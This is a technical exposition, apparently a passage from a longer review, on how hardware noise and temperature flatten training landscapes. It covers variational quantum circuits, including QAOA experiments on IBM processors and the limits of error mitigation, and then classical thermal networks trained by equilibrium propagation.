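Chemistry circuits can be even deeper. Unitary coupled cluster, a standard design for molecules, needs a depth that grows at least as fast as n² times the number of electrons when the qubits form a line. A sparse version needs a depth that grows as n, but this is still too deep to avoid the plateau.

This weakens a common argument for such designs. Many researchers had hoped that circuits built around the structure of a problem would avoid noise-free plateaus, and saw shallow, generic "hardware-efficient" circuits as the troublesome ones. Wang and colleagues point out that every extra layer reduces trainability under noise, whatever the reason for adding it. They suggest reconsidering shallow circuits, provided their noise-free plateaus can be dealt with in some other way.

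### MaxCut in simulation and a test on hardware

Wang and colleagues simulated QAOA with more realistic noise than the theorem assumes, using a model based on detailed measurements of IBM's five-qubit Ourense device. They first kept the problem at five nodes and varied the number of rounds. For each setting, they generated 100 random graphs, trained ten times on each graph and kept the best run, using 1,000 shots for every estimate of the loss. They scored each result by its approximation ratio, the energy reached in training divided by the best possible energy.

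Without noise, the score improved with every extra round, but with noise it got worse after two rounds. Part of this drop could have come from noise worsening the measured score of good angles, so Wang and colleagues also evaluated the angles from noisy training in a noiseless simulation. That score fell too, but only beyond four rounds, so noise had spoiled the search for good angles as well as the final reading. The largest slope, averaged over graphs and random angles, fell roughly exponentially with the number of rounds.

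A second set of simulations also used four rounds but increased the size of the graphs, with 60 graphs at each size. The circuit depth grew in proportion to the number of nodes. From eight nodes upwards, noisy training scored below the level that the Goemans–Williamson algorithm, a fast classical method, guarantees. A five-node graph has only 16 possible divisions, few enough to check by hand, so simulations on such small problems are useful for showing the trend but not for comparing quantum computers with classical ones.

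The hardware test used IBM's 27-qubit Montreal processor. The circuit was related to QAOA for a chain of interacting magnets and had one layer fewer than the number of qubits. Only the first two qubits were measured. Wang and colleagues averaged one slope in the last layer over 100 random settings, with 8,192 shots per estimate. The average fell roughly exponentially up to about nine qubits, but declined more slowly without noise. Beyond nine qubits, the slope varied no more than the sampling error, so we can't tell from these measurements whether the decay continued.

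### Why a careful start does not remove it

A noise-free barren plateau can still contain a narrow gorge, and training can start there if someone already knows roughly where it is. The bound for a noise-induced plateau, however, holds at every parameter setting, including those in the gorge and at the minimum.

The 50-qubit product loss from the previous section shows the difference. Its typical slope at a random start was 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹. If all the angles start at 0.1 radians, close to the minimum, the slope is 0.044, and about 500 readings with a spread of 1 are enough to detect it. If a 1,000-layer circuit had this same landscape, with global depolarising noise of 0.01 per layer, the good start would still improve the slope by a factor of more than a billion, but the noise would reduce it from 0.044 to 0.0000019. Detecting that takes nearly 3 × 10¹¹ readings, or about three days at a million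 shots per second. Noise at this level would shrink the slope by the same factor during fine-tuning, however good the starting angles.

Some remedies for noise-free plateaus change the circuit rather than the starting point. One is to make many gates share a parameter, so that their effects add up. Wang and colleagues show that if g gates share a parameter, the upper bound on the slope grows by a factor of g but still contains the factor qᴸ⁺¹. Sharing an angle among a hundred gates therefore raises the bound a hundredfold, and enough extra layers cancel that gain.

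### Other kinds of noise

Local Pauli noise pushes qubits towards complete randomness, but other hardware errors can have different effects. In *Emergence of noise-induced barren plateaus in arbitrary layered noise models*, Schumann, Wilhelm and Ciani (2023) studied circuits in which almost any physical process can follow each layer, as long as its effect depends only on the current state.

Their first argument uses the parameter-shift rule. The two runs that the rule compares differ in only one gate, and after that gate they pass through the same layers and the same noise. Schumann and colleagues measure how different the two states are with the trace distance, which is 1 if some measurement can always distinguish them and 0 if they are identical. No physical process can increase this distance. If each round of noise multiplies it by at most r, where r is below 1, then a slope in layer k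 of L is at most proportional to

rᴸ⁻ᵏ⁺¹.

For r = 0.99 and 1,000 layers, this factor is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ in the first layer and 0.90 in layer 991. The early parameters therefore have little effect on the output, but the factor does not strongly limit the effect of the last few. Schumann and colleagues explain this difference by strong energy relaxation, which keeps returning the qubits to the state measured as 0. The last layers then act on an orderly state instead of a random one, so their angles can still affect the output. Under unital noise, the slopes shrink for every parameter when the layers are random enough.

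The number r describes noise on the whole register, and it approaches 1 as the register grows. For example, if 50 qubits start either all at 0 or all at 1, a majority vote still easily distinguishes the two cases after each qubit has had a 1% chance of error. The argument is therefore most useful when the number of qubits is fixed and the number of layers grows. It doesn't replace the theorem for local Pauli noise, because that theorem's decay rate doesn't weaken as qubits are added.

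A second argument does not use the parameter-shift rule but assumes that each layer is random enough to be a 2-design. The variance of a slope then contains a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers after the gate whose parameter is varied, whatever the details of the noise. Such expressive layers also cause the noise-free plateau.

QAOA with shared angles generally satisfies neither assumption, so Schumann and colleagues simulated it on six-node graphs with amplitude damping, the standard model of energy relaxation, at a damping parameter of 0.004. Over 640 random settings, the average size and the variance of the slope both fell exponentially with depth, for both the first and last parameters. They attribute this to the weakness of the damping, which at first drives the state towards randomness much as depolarising noise does. However, their simulated states never became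 completely random. Schmitt and colleagues report hardware experiments in which relaxation stopped the decay and left a small but steady gradient.

### Can error mitigation restore the slope?

Error mitigation methods estimate the results that an error-free quantum device would produce. The experimenter runs the noisy circuit, often along with altered versions of it, and combines the results on an ordinary computer. Some of these methods reduce errors in the measured averages by orders of magnitude, which gave reason to hope that they would also restore the slope of the loss.

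If c = 0 in the depolarising formula and we know the shrinkage factor, we can divide each reading by it and recover the noiseless loss on average. But like any rescaling of the loss, this increases the scatter by the same factor as the slope, so we need exactly as many shots as before.

Wang, Czarnik and colleagues (2021), in *Can Error Mitigation Improve Trainability of Noisy Variational Quantum Algorithms?*, turned this comparison into a general test. They take two points on the landscape and ask how many shots it takes to tell their losses apart:

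relative resolvability = shots needed without mitigation / shots needed with it.

A value above 1 means mitigation helps. The value is 1 when the same linear correction applies to both points, as in the division above.

They then proved a limit for a wide class of error mitigation methods under local depolarising noise. The class covers any weighted sum of measurements on the outputs of noisy circuits, including measurements on several copies of a state at once or with the help of noiseless extra qubits at the end. If the depth grows at least in proportion to n, all these measurements come exponentially close to values that don't depend on the parameters. Undoing this concentration takes exponentially many shots, copies or other resources, because the noise has already removed the information from the circuit's output before mitigation begins.

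Wang, Czarnik and colleagues also examined four methods outside this extreme regime:

- Zero-noise extrapolation runs the circuit at two or more noise levels and extrapolates to zero. For global depolarising noise, with p = 0.01, 100 layers and a second run at twice the noise, their formula for the simplest version gives a resolvability of at most 0.54. Mitigation then nearly doubles the number of shots.
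- Virtual distillation measures several copies of the noisy state together to suppress errors. It never improved resolvability under global depolarising noise, and more copies made it worse.
- Probabilistic error cancellation adds and subtracts the results of randomly altered circuits so that the errors cancel on average. Under global depolarising noise it gives a gain of at most 4/3 for one qubit and about 1.07 for two, and the gain vanishes as qubits are added. For local noise in large, deep circuits it makes matters worse.
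- Clifford data regression learns a linear correction from similar circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate. It leaves resolvability unchanged if both points get the same correction.

The last method did help in simulated training. Wang, Czarnik and colleagues ran QAOA on 36 random five-node graphs, with one to eight rounds and between 10 million and 150 million shots per training run. Training with the correction found better angles at every depth and shot budget. They attribute this to the fact that noise can distort a landscape as well as flatten it, for instance by moving the minimum, and a correction that varies across the landscape can undo some of that distortion. The circuits were shallow enough to train, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem.

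Robbiati, Sopena and colleagues (2023) later took the same approach in *Real-time error mitigation for variational optimization on quantum hardware*, updating the correction during training whenever the device's noise had drifted too far. They tested it on a single superconducting qubit and in simulations of up to eight qubits. They say it can reduce distortion but can't remove exponential concentration. *Quantum Doeblin Coefficients* (2025) proves a similar limit by showing that any mitigation protocol needs a minimum number of noisy states to succeed.

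The most recent reply gives more reason for optimism about small circuits. In *Restoring quantum neural network trainability through reusable calibration*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2026) build a reference circuit with the same layout as the one they want to train, but set its angles so that it should leave every input unchanged. They feed in each possible bit string, record how the noise changes it, and calculate a correction that stays fixed throughout training. Four qubits need 16 inputs, but twenty would need about a million, so the method is practical only for small blocks.

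In simulations with five qubits and four layers, where the ideal loss was −1, training reached −0.953 with this correction, −0.839 without mitigation and −0.958 on a noiseless device. Zero-noise extrapolation reached −0.817, worse than no mitigation, which fits the earlier analysis. On an IBM processor, 150 steps of training reached −0.86 with the correction and −0.42 without it. Some of that gap may come from the correction itself, because it changes the reported loss even when the angles are the same.

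Shen and colleagues also simulated a 100-qubit classifier. At the lower of two noise levels, the correction raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 83.6%, compared with 84.4% without noise. The qubits formed 25 separate blocks of four, with no gates between blocks, so this doesn't test a large, deep circuit. The correction also gave larger gradients over much of the landscape, but this helps only if the scatter in the gradient estimates grows by less. Shen and colleagues don't claim to eliminate the sampling overhead.

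### Correcting only some of the qubits

Unlike mitigation, error correction spreads the information in one qubit over many physical qubits and repairs faults while the circuit is running, before the information is lost. With enough resources it can avoid the noise-induced plateau, but early machines may have enough qubits to protect only part of a circuit.

Bultrini, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The battle of clean and dirty qubits*, modelled circuits with some perfect qubits and some noisy ones. In simulations of four, six and eight qubits, a single noisy qubit flattened the loss exponentially once the circuit was deep enough, because the gates that link qubits spread its errors to the rest. The perfect qubits slowed this flattening. In a simplified circuit that they could solve, the effective number of noisy layers was roughly the actual number multiplied by the fraction of qubits that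 were noisy. For a 16-qubit circuit with 1,000 layers and an error probability of 0.01 per layer, the noise factor in their bound is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ if all the qubits are noisy. If only one is noisy, the circuit behaves as though it had 62 noisy layers, and the factor is 0.54.

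## When hardware noise does not flatten the landscape

Pauli noise flattens the loss because it drives the qubits toward a completely random state, which no later gate can change. Superconducting qubits also lose energy to their surroundings, a process called energy relaxation. A qubit in its higher-energy state, which reads 1, drops to its ground state, which reads 0. The ground state isn't random, so a later gate can still rotate the qubit and change the output. Relaxation is the standard example of non-unital noise, which pushes qubits toward a particular state.

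### One qubit relaxing to its ground state

Suppose a qubit that would read 1 relaxes with probability p in each round of noise. If Z is its average reading, with a 0 counted as +1 and a 1 as −1, one round gives

new Z = (1 − p) × Z + p.

Depolarising noise that shrinks Z by the same factor lacks the "+ p" at the end.

With p = 0.1, a qubit's Z value rises from −1 to 0.04 after seven rounds, where a measurement is almost random, and to 0.92 after thirty. If a gate then rotates the qubit through an angle θ and one more round of noise follows, the average reading is 0.82 cos θ + 0.1, so the slope can be as large as 0.82. Depolarising noise would have brought Z to −0.04 after thirty rounds, and the largest slope would be only 0.04.

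Under relaxation, a late gate keeps its effect on the output, but the starting state has almost none. A qubit that starts at Z = +1 stays there, while one that starts at Z = −1 moves towards +1. Their Z values start 2 apart but differ by only 0.08 after thirty rounds, the same difference that depolarising noise leaves.

In a real circuit, gates act between the rounds of noise and keep rotating the qubit away from its ground state. If these rotations are random, the average of X² + Y² + Z², which is 0 for a completely random qubit and at most 1, settles at

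3p / (4 − p).

This is 0.077 for p = 0.1 and 0.0075 for p = 0.01, so weak relaxation leaves the qubit nearly random. A single qubit can also take many layers to settle, roughly a thousand at p = 0.004, the damping Schumann and colleagues used in their QAOA simulations. That may be why they saw gradients fall exponentially even for the last parameter.

### Limit sets

Singkanipa and Lidar extend this picture to many qubits with the coherence vector, the list of averages that gates rotate and noise shrinks. Non-unital noise also adds a fixed shift to this vector, like the "+ p" above. After many layers, the vector is the sum of what remains of the starting state and all the shifts, each rotated and shrunk by the layers that came after it. The starting state's contribution vanishes as the circuit gets deeper, but the shifts' contribution doesn't, because the most recent shifts have passed through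 too few layers to shrink much.

Under unital noise there are no shifts, so the loss tends to a single value, that of the completely random state. With shifts, it ends up somewhere in an interval, which Singkanipa and Lidar call a noise-induced limit set. The value it approaches depends on the angles of the later gates, so two settings can still give different losses, and by the parameter-shift rule the slope can then be nonzero. The landscape is therefore not necessarily a plateau, although Singkanipa and Lidar describe this case as concentration too.

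Their definition of a noise-induced plateau requires the slopes to vanish in every layer, even if the number of qubits stays fixed. One surviving slope near the end is therefore enough to rule it out. They prove that such slopes survive if two conditions hold:

- In the early layers, the noise shrinks the difference between any two coherence vectors to less than half its length each time.
- In the last few layers, the noise is non-unital and doesn't completely erase any part of the vector.

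For relaxation, the first condition requires p to exceed 3/4 in every layer, which is far more relaxation than usable hardware would have. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so gradients may also persist when relaxation is much weaker.

The figure of 3/4 also comes from a one-qubit calculation and doesn't carry over directly to a large register. For example, suppose two eight-qubit states differ only in the first qubit, and the other seven are completely random. Relaxation with p = 0.8 shrinks the difference in the first qubit but makes the other seven less random, and the overall difference between the two coherence vectors grows. Singkanipa and Lidar leave open how often real noise satisfies their assumption that such differences shrink.

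They also simulated three-qubit circuits with p = 0.3 and tracked the slopes for one angle in the first layer, one in the middle and one in the last. Under depolarising noise, all three slopes fell exponentially as they added layers. Under relaxation, the slope in the last layer stayed nearly constant, and slopes were larger for gates closer to the end.

### Deep circuits that behave like shallow ones

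*Noise-induced shallow circuits and the absence of barren plateaus* (Mele, Angrisani and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result that also covers weak relaxation. The proof assumes that noise acts separately on each qubit after every layer, and that the two-qubit gates are random enough to be 2-designs. If the noise is non-unital and the loss involves only a few qubits, the variance of a slope falls exponentially with the number of layers between its gate and the end of the circuit, not with the total depth.

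We can see why by working backwards from the measurement. A round of relaxation turns a final average Z into (1 − p)Z + p. The constant p doesn't depend on anything earlier in the circuit, and the term that does has shrunk. Each further step back converts more of the measured quantity into constants. The gates near the end determine how these constants combine, so they still control the output.

The proof gives an upper bound on how many final layers are needed to predict the output. For relaxation with p = 0.1, the last 62 layers determine the average reading of a qubit to within 0.1 in at least nine out of ten random circuits. For p = 0.01, about 620 layers are enough. We could delete all earlier layers, even from a circuit with a million layers. If the allowed error shrinks as an inverse power of the number of qubits n, the number of layers that matter grows only as log n. Mele and colleagues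 count only these last layers as trainable.

This effective shallowness also removes the plateau that a deep random circuit would have without noise. For the average reading of one qubit, the variance over random circuits is provably at least p²/3, or 0.0033 when p = 0.1, at any depth and for any number of qubits. *Noisy Monitored Quantum Circuits* gives the same explanation, that shallow circuits with local losses don't have plateaus. A global loss still flattens exponentially with the number of qubits.

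Mele and colleagues warn against reading this as good news. If a circuit's early layers don't affect its output, it can't perform a computation that depends on them, and an ordinary computer can often estimate the output. However, their result describes typical circuits, and they point to an exception called the quantum refrigerator, which uses non-unital noise to keep a specially designed computation running for an exponentially long time. They also prove that if the noise is strong enough, the early layers lose their effect in every circuit.

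Designers can also add relaxation on purpose. Zapusek, Rojkov and Reiter (2025), in *Scaling Quantum Algorithms via Dissipation*, simulated circuits that repeatedly reset some helper qubits. As they added qubits, the variance of a slope in the last layer stayed constant, but it fell exponentially in the same kind of circuit without resets. The comparison included no other noise, and a slope in the last layer is the least likely to vanish.

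### The test on IBM processors

Schmitt and colleagues looked for noise-induced plateaus on four IBM processors: Brisbane, Kyiv and Sherbrooke, with 127 qubits each, and Fez, with 156. Most of their results come from Brisbane. They ran QAOA circuits on chains of 8, 20, 45, 65 and 102 qubits, with random interactions between neighbours. The loss was local, meaning it was a sum of terms that each involved one or two qubits. Each layer had two angles, shared by all the qubits, and the deepest circuits had 120 layers and so 240 angles.

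The longest circuits ran for about 630 microseconds. The qubits on Brisbane had an average relaxation time, T₁, of about 240 microseconds. A qubit left alone for a time T₁ has a 63% probability of relaxing, so most qubits had ample time to relax.

Measuring every slope separately would have taken a great many runs. Pérez-Salinas, Wang and Bonet-Monroig (2023), in *Analyzing variational quantum landscapes with information content*, had developed a cheaper way to estimate the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared slopes. It works as follows:

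1. Measure the loss at many random settings of the angles.
2. Walk from one setting to another, and divide each change in the loss by the distance between the two settings.
3. Choose a threshold ε. Write "+" for a result above ε, "−" for a result below −ε and "0" for anything in between.
4. Find the fraction p of successive pairs that each of the six combinations of different symbols makes up, such as "+" followed by "0". The information content is the sum of −p log₆ p over the six.
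5. Try other thresholds until the information content is as large as possible.

If m is the number of angles and ε* is the best threshold, then

gradient norm ≈ ε* × √m.

When the threshold is far too high, every symbol is "0" and the information content is zero, and when it is far too low, no symbol is "0". The symbols are most varied when the threshold is close to the typical slope along the walk. The factor √m is needed because the slope in a random direction is typically only about 1/√m of the size of the full gradient.

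The estimate can be off by a small constant factor, which matters little when the question is whether the gradient decays exponentially. The distance between settings is a larger concern. If we draw 240 angles uniformly from the full circle, two settings are typically about 40 radians apart, so each step measures an average slope along a path with many rises and falls. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much the loss varies between random settings, and less on the slope at any one of them.

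Schmitt and colleagues used up to 200 settings per circuit, with at least 16,384 shots for each. They divided the gradient norm by the typical size of the loss, which grows as √n, so that they could compare different numbers of qubits. In every case the gradient first fell quickly and then levelled off:

| Qubits | Runtime at levelling off (microseconds) | Approximate layers by then | Remaining gradient |
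|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 230 | 50 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 180 | 30 | 0.004 |
| 45 | 180 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 65 | 230 | 20 | 0.025 |
| 102 | 270 | 12 | 0.025 |

The layer counts follow from the formula Schmitt and colleagues fitted to the runtimes. Larger registers needed fewer layers because each layer was applied sequentially along the chain, so every added qubit made it take longer. At 102 qubits the gradient stayed level from about 12 layers to 120. The 8-qubit measurements stop near the point where the curve levels off, so the evidence for a lasting floor there comes mainly from simulation.

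### Simulations and checks

For eight qubits, Schmitt and colleagues could simulate the whole circuit under different kinds of noise. Without noise, the gradient levelled off at 0.05. With depolarising noise, it decayed exponentially, as described earlier. A more realistic model combined relaxation with dephasing, which scrambles a qubit without changing its energy, and used relaxation and dephasing times like the hardware's. In this model, the gradient followed the curve for weak depolarising noise almost exactly for about 170 microseconds, then levelled off at 0.002, the same value as on the hardware.

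The floor therefore keeps the gradient from vanishing, but the gradient is still 25 times smaller than without noise, so measuring it to the same relative accuracy takes about 625 times as many shots.

Schmitt and colleagues tested whether random scatter could have produced the floor on the hardware. They replaced the measured losses with random samples that had the right spread, and the resulting gradient was well below the measured one. They also ran a 102-qubit circuit with 30 layers at 600 settings, then repeated all 600 four days later. The two sets of losses agreed closely, even though the circuit ran for about 330 microseconds, past the point where the gradient had levelled off. The variation between settings was therefore a real property of the device, although the losses changed between runs by more than sampling error alone would explain.

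The flattening also appeared on the other three processors, with a different pattern of interactions, and in a faster version of the 45-qubit circuit. In a 68-qubit test, two standard techniques for reducing errors lowered the gradient slightly and did not remove the flattening.

The explanation for when the flattening starts is less certain. Schmitt and colleagues assume that it starts once a qubit's probability of having relaxed over the whole runtime reaches 3/4, a figure they take from Singkanipa and Lidar. From it they calculate an effective T₁ of 188 microseconds at 102 qubits, compared with a measured average of 236, and conclude that roughly the worst fifth of the qubits determine when the curve flattens. But Singkanipa and Lidar's proof requires a probability of 3/4 in each layer. A layer on Brisbane added about 3.3 microseconds, during which an average qubit relaxes with a probability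 of only 1.4%. Schmitt and colleagues also point out that the effective and average T₁ would coincide if the true threshold were somewhere between 0.45 and 0.65.

### What the gradient norm can hide

The gradient norm combines the slopes for all the angles, so it can stay large when most of them have vanished. In the one-qubit example with p = 0.1 and random rotations, the variance of the slope shrinks by a factor of 0.87 with each layer further from the end. The last 20 layers then contribute 94% or more of the total squared gradient, however many layers come before them. In a 120-layer circuit, a typical slope in the first layer is about 4,000 times smaller than in the last, and measuring it to the same relative accuracy takes about 16 million times as many shots.

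The IBM experiment can't show whether only the later layers have much influence or all the angles keep usable slopes. Schmitt and colleagues favour the first interpretation, but to test it directly they would have to vary early and late angles separately.

Their 20-qubit data also look less encouraging than the levelled-off gradient suggests, because the losses at different settings shrank and appeared to approach a common value as the circuits got deeper. But at 102 qubits, the spread of losses hardly changed after about ten layers.

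A surviving gradient also doesn't show that training works. Pérez-Salinas and colleagues describe high information content as necessary but not sufficient for optimisation, because it doesn't indicate how good a minimum an optimiser would reach. Schmitt and colleagues didn't train their circuits, and say that a finite gradient doesn't imply successful training.

Singkanipa and Lidar simulated training on circuits with three to nine qubits and five layers, where the best possible loss was zero. Both depolarising noise and relaxation quickly raised the final loss. Relaxation did slightly less harm up to an error probability between 0.15 and 0.3, depending on the number of qubits. With stronger noise, the loss under depolarising noise levelled off at the value for a completely random state, but under relaxation it kept rising. Strong relaxation gave the worse result, even though its landscape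 still had slopes, because it pulled the qubits towards a state unrelated to the problem.

### How the theorem and the experiment can both be right

The theorem for Pauli noise assumes that every layer shrinks all three averages of every qubit and adds no shift. IBM's processors don't meet this condition, because their qubits relax.

Even a little relaxation changes the conclusion for the last layers. Mele and colleagues show that the shift can shrink as a power of n without making the variance of a local loss exponentially small. But a smaller shift leaves less to measure, especially when other errors are present. In the one-qubit example with p = 0.01, the typical length of the vector (X, Y, Z) settles at 0.087. If depolarising noise also multiplies all three averages by 0.99 in each layer, the length settles at 0.055, or at 0.022 if the factor is 0.9. A device with mostly Pauli errors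 can therefore have a floor too low to be useful.

The requirement that all three averages shrink also matters, because dephasing is unital but leaves Z unchanged. Mele and colleagues give the example of a three-qubit circuit made only of Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit when the other two are both 1. Under dephasing, the starting states 000 and 100 remain perfectly distinguishable at any depth. With random gates this protection disappears, and they prove that slopes vanish exponentially with depth under any unital noise.

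The theorem and the experiment are compatible if relaxation keeps the last layers active in a circuit with a local loss. The theorem limits every slope when the noise is purely Pauli, while the experiment measures the combined size of all the slopes on devices that also relax. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that noise-induced plateaus may never appear on real hardware, since relaxation is unavoidable. This can be true only of the gradient as a whole, because the slopes in early layers still vanish as the circuit gets deeper, much as they do under Pauli noise.

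Schmitt and colleagues also warn that starting from parameters trained elsewhere may not improve results on devices with strong relaxation. If only the last layers affect the output, good values for the earlier layers' parameters make almost no difference to it, and the gradients for refining them on the device are almost zero.

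## How temperature flattens the loss of a classical physical network

On a noisy quantum processor, errors can erase a parameter's effect before the measurement. Heat can do the same in a classical network of fluctuating units, because a hot unit hardly responds to its neighbours. For the simplest networks, we can calculate exactly how much slope the loss retains at each temperature, but the experimental evidence is much more limited.

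### One unit

A two-state unit in a field h has an average state of tanh(βh), where β is the inverse temperature. If we train the unit by adjusting h, the slope of this average is

β × sech²(βh), where sech²(x) = 1 − tanh²(x).

At h = 1, the slope is 0.10 for β = 0.1, 0.14 for β = 2 and 0.0009 for β = 5. In a hot unit, random flips outweigh the effect of the field, so changing the field slightly makes little difference. A cold unit is saturated, meaning it already spends nearly all its time in the state +1, and a slightly stronger or weaker field leaves it there.

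The slope is largest where βh × tanh(βh) = ½, which gives βh ≈ 0.77. For h = 1, this maximum slope is 0.45. Readings also scatter less as the unit saturates. By the sampling formula σ²/g², the slope is therefore easiest to detect at a slightly lower temperature, near βh = 1.2.

A unit with no field doesn't saturate. Its slope is β, so cooling always makes it steeper. A trained network usually contains units in both strong and weak fields, so no single temperature is best for all of them.

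Raising the temperature of a single hot unit another tenfold reduces its slope only about tenfold. The loss of slope becomes exponential only if the signal passes through many units.

### A chain of units

Suppose eleven units form a line, with L = 10 links between neighbours. A link has energy −J if its two units agree and +J if they disagree, and no fields act on the units. This is the one-dimensional Ising model.

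We can describe each link by the product of its two units' states, which is +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. The link then has the same two energies as a single unit in a field J, so its average is tanh(βJ). In an open chain the links are independent of one another. If we multiply all ten together, every middle unit appears twice and cancels, which leaves the product of the first and last units. Their correlation is therefore

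tanh(βJ)ᴸ.

For L = 10, this is 0.69 at βJ = 2 and about 10⁻¹⁰ at βJ = 0.1. A small field on the first unit changes the average of the last one with a slope of

β × tanh(βJ)ᴸ.

With J = 1, the slope is 1.4 in the cold chain and about 10⁻¹¹ in the hot one.

Detecting the correlation takes two or three independent samples in the cold chain and about 10²⁰ in the hot one, according to the sampling formula. At a billion samples per second, collecting 10²⁰ samples would take more than 3,000 years.

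In training, the couplings themselves are usually the parameters. If we hold the first unit at +1 as the input and read the last unit as the output, the average output is the product of tanh(βJᵢ) over the ten links. Its slope with respect to one coupling Jₖ is

β × sech²(βJₖ) × (the product of tanh(βJᵢ) over the other nine links).

With every coupling equal to 1, the slope is 0.10 at β = 2, about 10⁻¹⁰ at β = 0.1 and 0.0009 at β = 5. It is now largest at about β = 1.7, much colder than for a single unit, because the signal must pass through nine other links. Each extra link multiplies the slope by tanh(β). Twenty extra links roughly halve it at β = 2, but divide it by about 10²⁰ at β = 0.1. The factor tanh(βJ)ᴸ resembles the factor (1 − p)ᴸ for depolarising noise, except that training can change J but not p.

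The definition of a barren plateau concerns random parameters, so suppose we draw each coupling uniformly between −1 and 1. For two or more links the average slope is zero, and each extra link multiplies its variance by

1 − tanh(β)/β.

This is 0.52 at β = 2, 0.24 at β = 1 and 0.0033 at β = 0.1. By the definition, the chain has a barren plateau at any fixed temperature above zero, because a few randomly weak links are enough to block the signal. The decay is much faster at higher temperatures.

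A chain is also unusually fragile because the signal has only one route through it. Suppose instead that each of the nine middle layers has 32 units, all connected to every unit in the next layer, and that the couplings have random signs with βJ = ±0.1. There are then 32⁹ direct routes from a given input unit to a given output unit. Their contributions partly cancel, and a typical total is about 0.0006, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ for the single route. By this rough count, each further layer multiplies the correlation by 0.56. The correlation still decays exponentially, but much more slowly, and wider layers or slightly stronger couplings could stop the decay.

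### Slopes as covariances

The chain formula is a special case of a rule that applies to any network in equilibrium. Suppose a parameter θ contributes −θ × f to the energy, where f depends on the states of the units. For a coupling between two units, f is the product of their states. If C is the loss for a given configuration, then

slope of the average loss = β × (average of C × f − average of C × average of f).

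The expression in brackets is the covariance of C and f, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The rule arises because raising θ by a small amount δ multiplies the Boltzmann weight of each configuration by exp(βδf), making configurations with an above-average f more likely. If those configurations tend to have a high loss, the average loss rises.

If the units have two states and the loss stays between −1 and 1, the covariance can't exceed 1 in size, so the slope for any coupling is at most β at every parameter setting. This limit is mild, since at β = 0.1 it still allows a slope of 0.1. Slopes are exponentially small only when the covariance is too, as it is between the two ends of a hot chain.

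Equilibrium propagation, a training method for physical networks, uses the network's own response to find all the slopes at once. Massar and Mognetti (2024), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, describe the original version, in which the network settles into a state of minimum energy:

1. Hold the input units at the values of a training example, let the network settle and record the product of the activations of each coupled pair.
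2. Pull the output units slightly towards the correct answer, let the network settle again and record the same products.
3. Divide the change in each product by the strength of the pull. Apart from a sign, this is the slope of the loss for that coupling.

Two settlings give the slopes for every coupling, however many there are.

At finite temperature, the network keeps fluctuating, and Massar and Mognetti show that these fluctuations can replace the pull towards the correct answer. The output drifts by chance, sometimes towards the correct answer and sometimes away from it. By the covariance rule, we only have to record how each product varies with the loss, then multiply their covariance by β. We need the correct answer to calculate the loss, but we don't have to apply it to the network.

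As the network cools, β grows and the fluctuations shrink. For continuous units resting at a single smooth energy minimum, Massar and Mognetti prove that the two effects balance and the slope approaches that of the zero-temperature network. The fluctuations of two-state units in a field, however, shrink exponentially as the units cool, much faster than β grows. This is the saturation seen in the single unit.

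Massar and Mognetti ran no numerical tests, but they warn that the covariances could be small and hard to measure, and expect performance to fall as the temperature rises. The hot chain is an extreme example, with a correlation that takes 10²⁰ samples to detect.

Litman (2025), in *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles*, measured how strong the pull must be for its effect to stand out from thermal sampling noise. The study simulated a network with one hidden layer that learned to classify pictures of clothing. At a pull strength of 0.01, the network's response was indistinguishable from sampling noise, and training stalled at 20–30% accuracy. At a strength of 1, the signal-to-noise ratio was about ten times higher and accuracy reached about 80%, close to ordinary backpropagation. However, a strong pull also changes what the network optimises, and the updates only partly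 matched the direction of the true gradient.

Litman varied the pull but not the temperature. The Boltzmann distribution divides the pull by the temperature, so raising the temperature tenfold should weaken a given pull as much as making it ten times smaller, and would weaken the couplings by the same factor. A hot network could therefore stall in the same way, though this is an inference from the formula.

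### Energy relative to temperature

The Boltzmann distribution depends on temperature only through the product βE. If we double every energy and the temperature, every equilibrium average stays the same. Raising the temperature is therefore harmful only when the energies don't rise in proportion.

Some hardware limits the coupling strength J. If J can't exceed 1 and β is 0.1, the correlation across ten links can't exceed 10⁻¹⁰, whatever the trained values are. A better starting point doesn't help, because the whole landscape is flat.

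In the other case, the couplings can grow but start small. Raising every J in the hot chain from 1 to 20 gives βJ = 2 and restores the correlation of 0.69. The landscape therefore has steep regions, but gradient descent from J = 1 is unlikely to reach them because the slope at that point is only 10⁻¹⁰. If all the couplings start at exactly zero, every slope in the chain is zero. A better starting point could make a great difference in this case.

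On p-bit hardware, β is often a setting, so the obvious remedy is to raise it, although colder networks take longer to produce independent samples. In a long chain with the p-bit update rule, the average state's dependence on its past decays in about 1.2 updates per unit at βJ = 0.1, but takes about 1,500 at βJ = 2. Even so, a few thousand updates per unit are far less work than drawing 10²⁰ samples. Saturation also limits cooling, because couplings with large βJ hardly respond to training.

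If we read the device before it reaches equilibrium, the size of the energies matters as well as their ratio to temperature, because larger energies push the units harder, which makes them move faster. *Increasing the clock speed of a thermodynamic computer by adding noise* (2024) proposes scaling up the interactions and adding a matching amount of random noise, so that the computer runs the same program in less time. The added noise is harmless because the energies rise in the same proportion. Whitelam reports that experimenters have since demonstrated the procedure with a colloidal particle, and calculates that the faster computer gives off more heat.

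### How thermodynamic computers work

The Langevin equation describes how the continuous units of a thermodynamic computer move. For a unit x it reads

rate of change of x = −μ × (slope of the energy with respect to x) + √(2μkT) × random noise.

The constant μ sets the speed. According to Whitelam, the basic time unit 1/μ is about a microsecond for existing electrical designs, a millisecond for mechanical oscillators and a nanosecond for superconducting junctions. The energy has three parts:

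- Each unit has an energy of its own, J₂x² + J₄x⁴, which keeps x from running away.
- Each unit also has an adjustable input or bias, which pushes it in one direction.
- An adjustable coupling Jᵢⱼ adds Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ for each connected pair, so each of the two units pushes the other.

*Thermodynamic computing out of equilibrium* (Whitelam and Casert, 2024) explains why the fourth-power term is necessary. If a unit has only the energy J₂x², an input I moves its average to I/(2J₂). This response is linear in I, so a network of such units can only compute linear functions. The fourth-power term makes the response nonlinear, which lets the unit act as a neuron.

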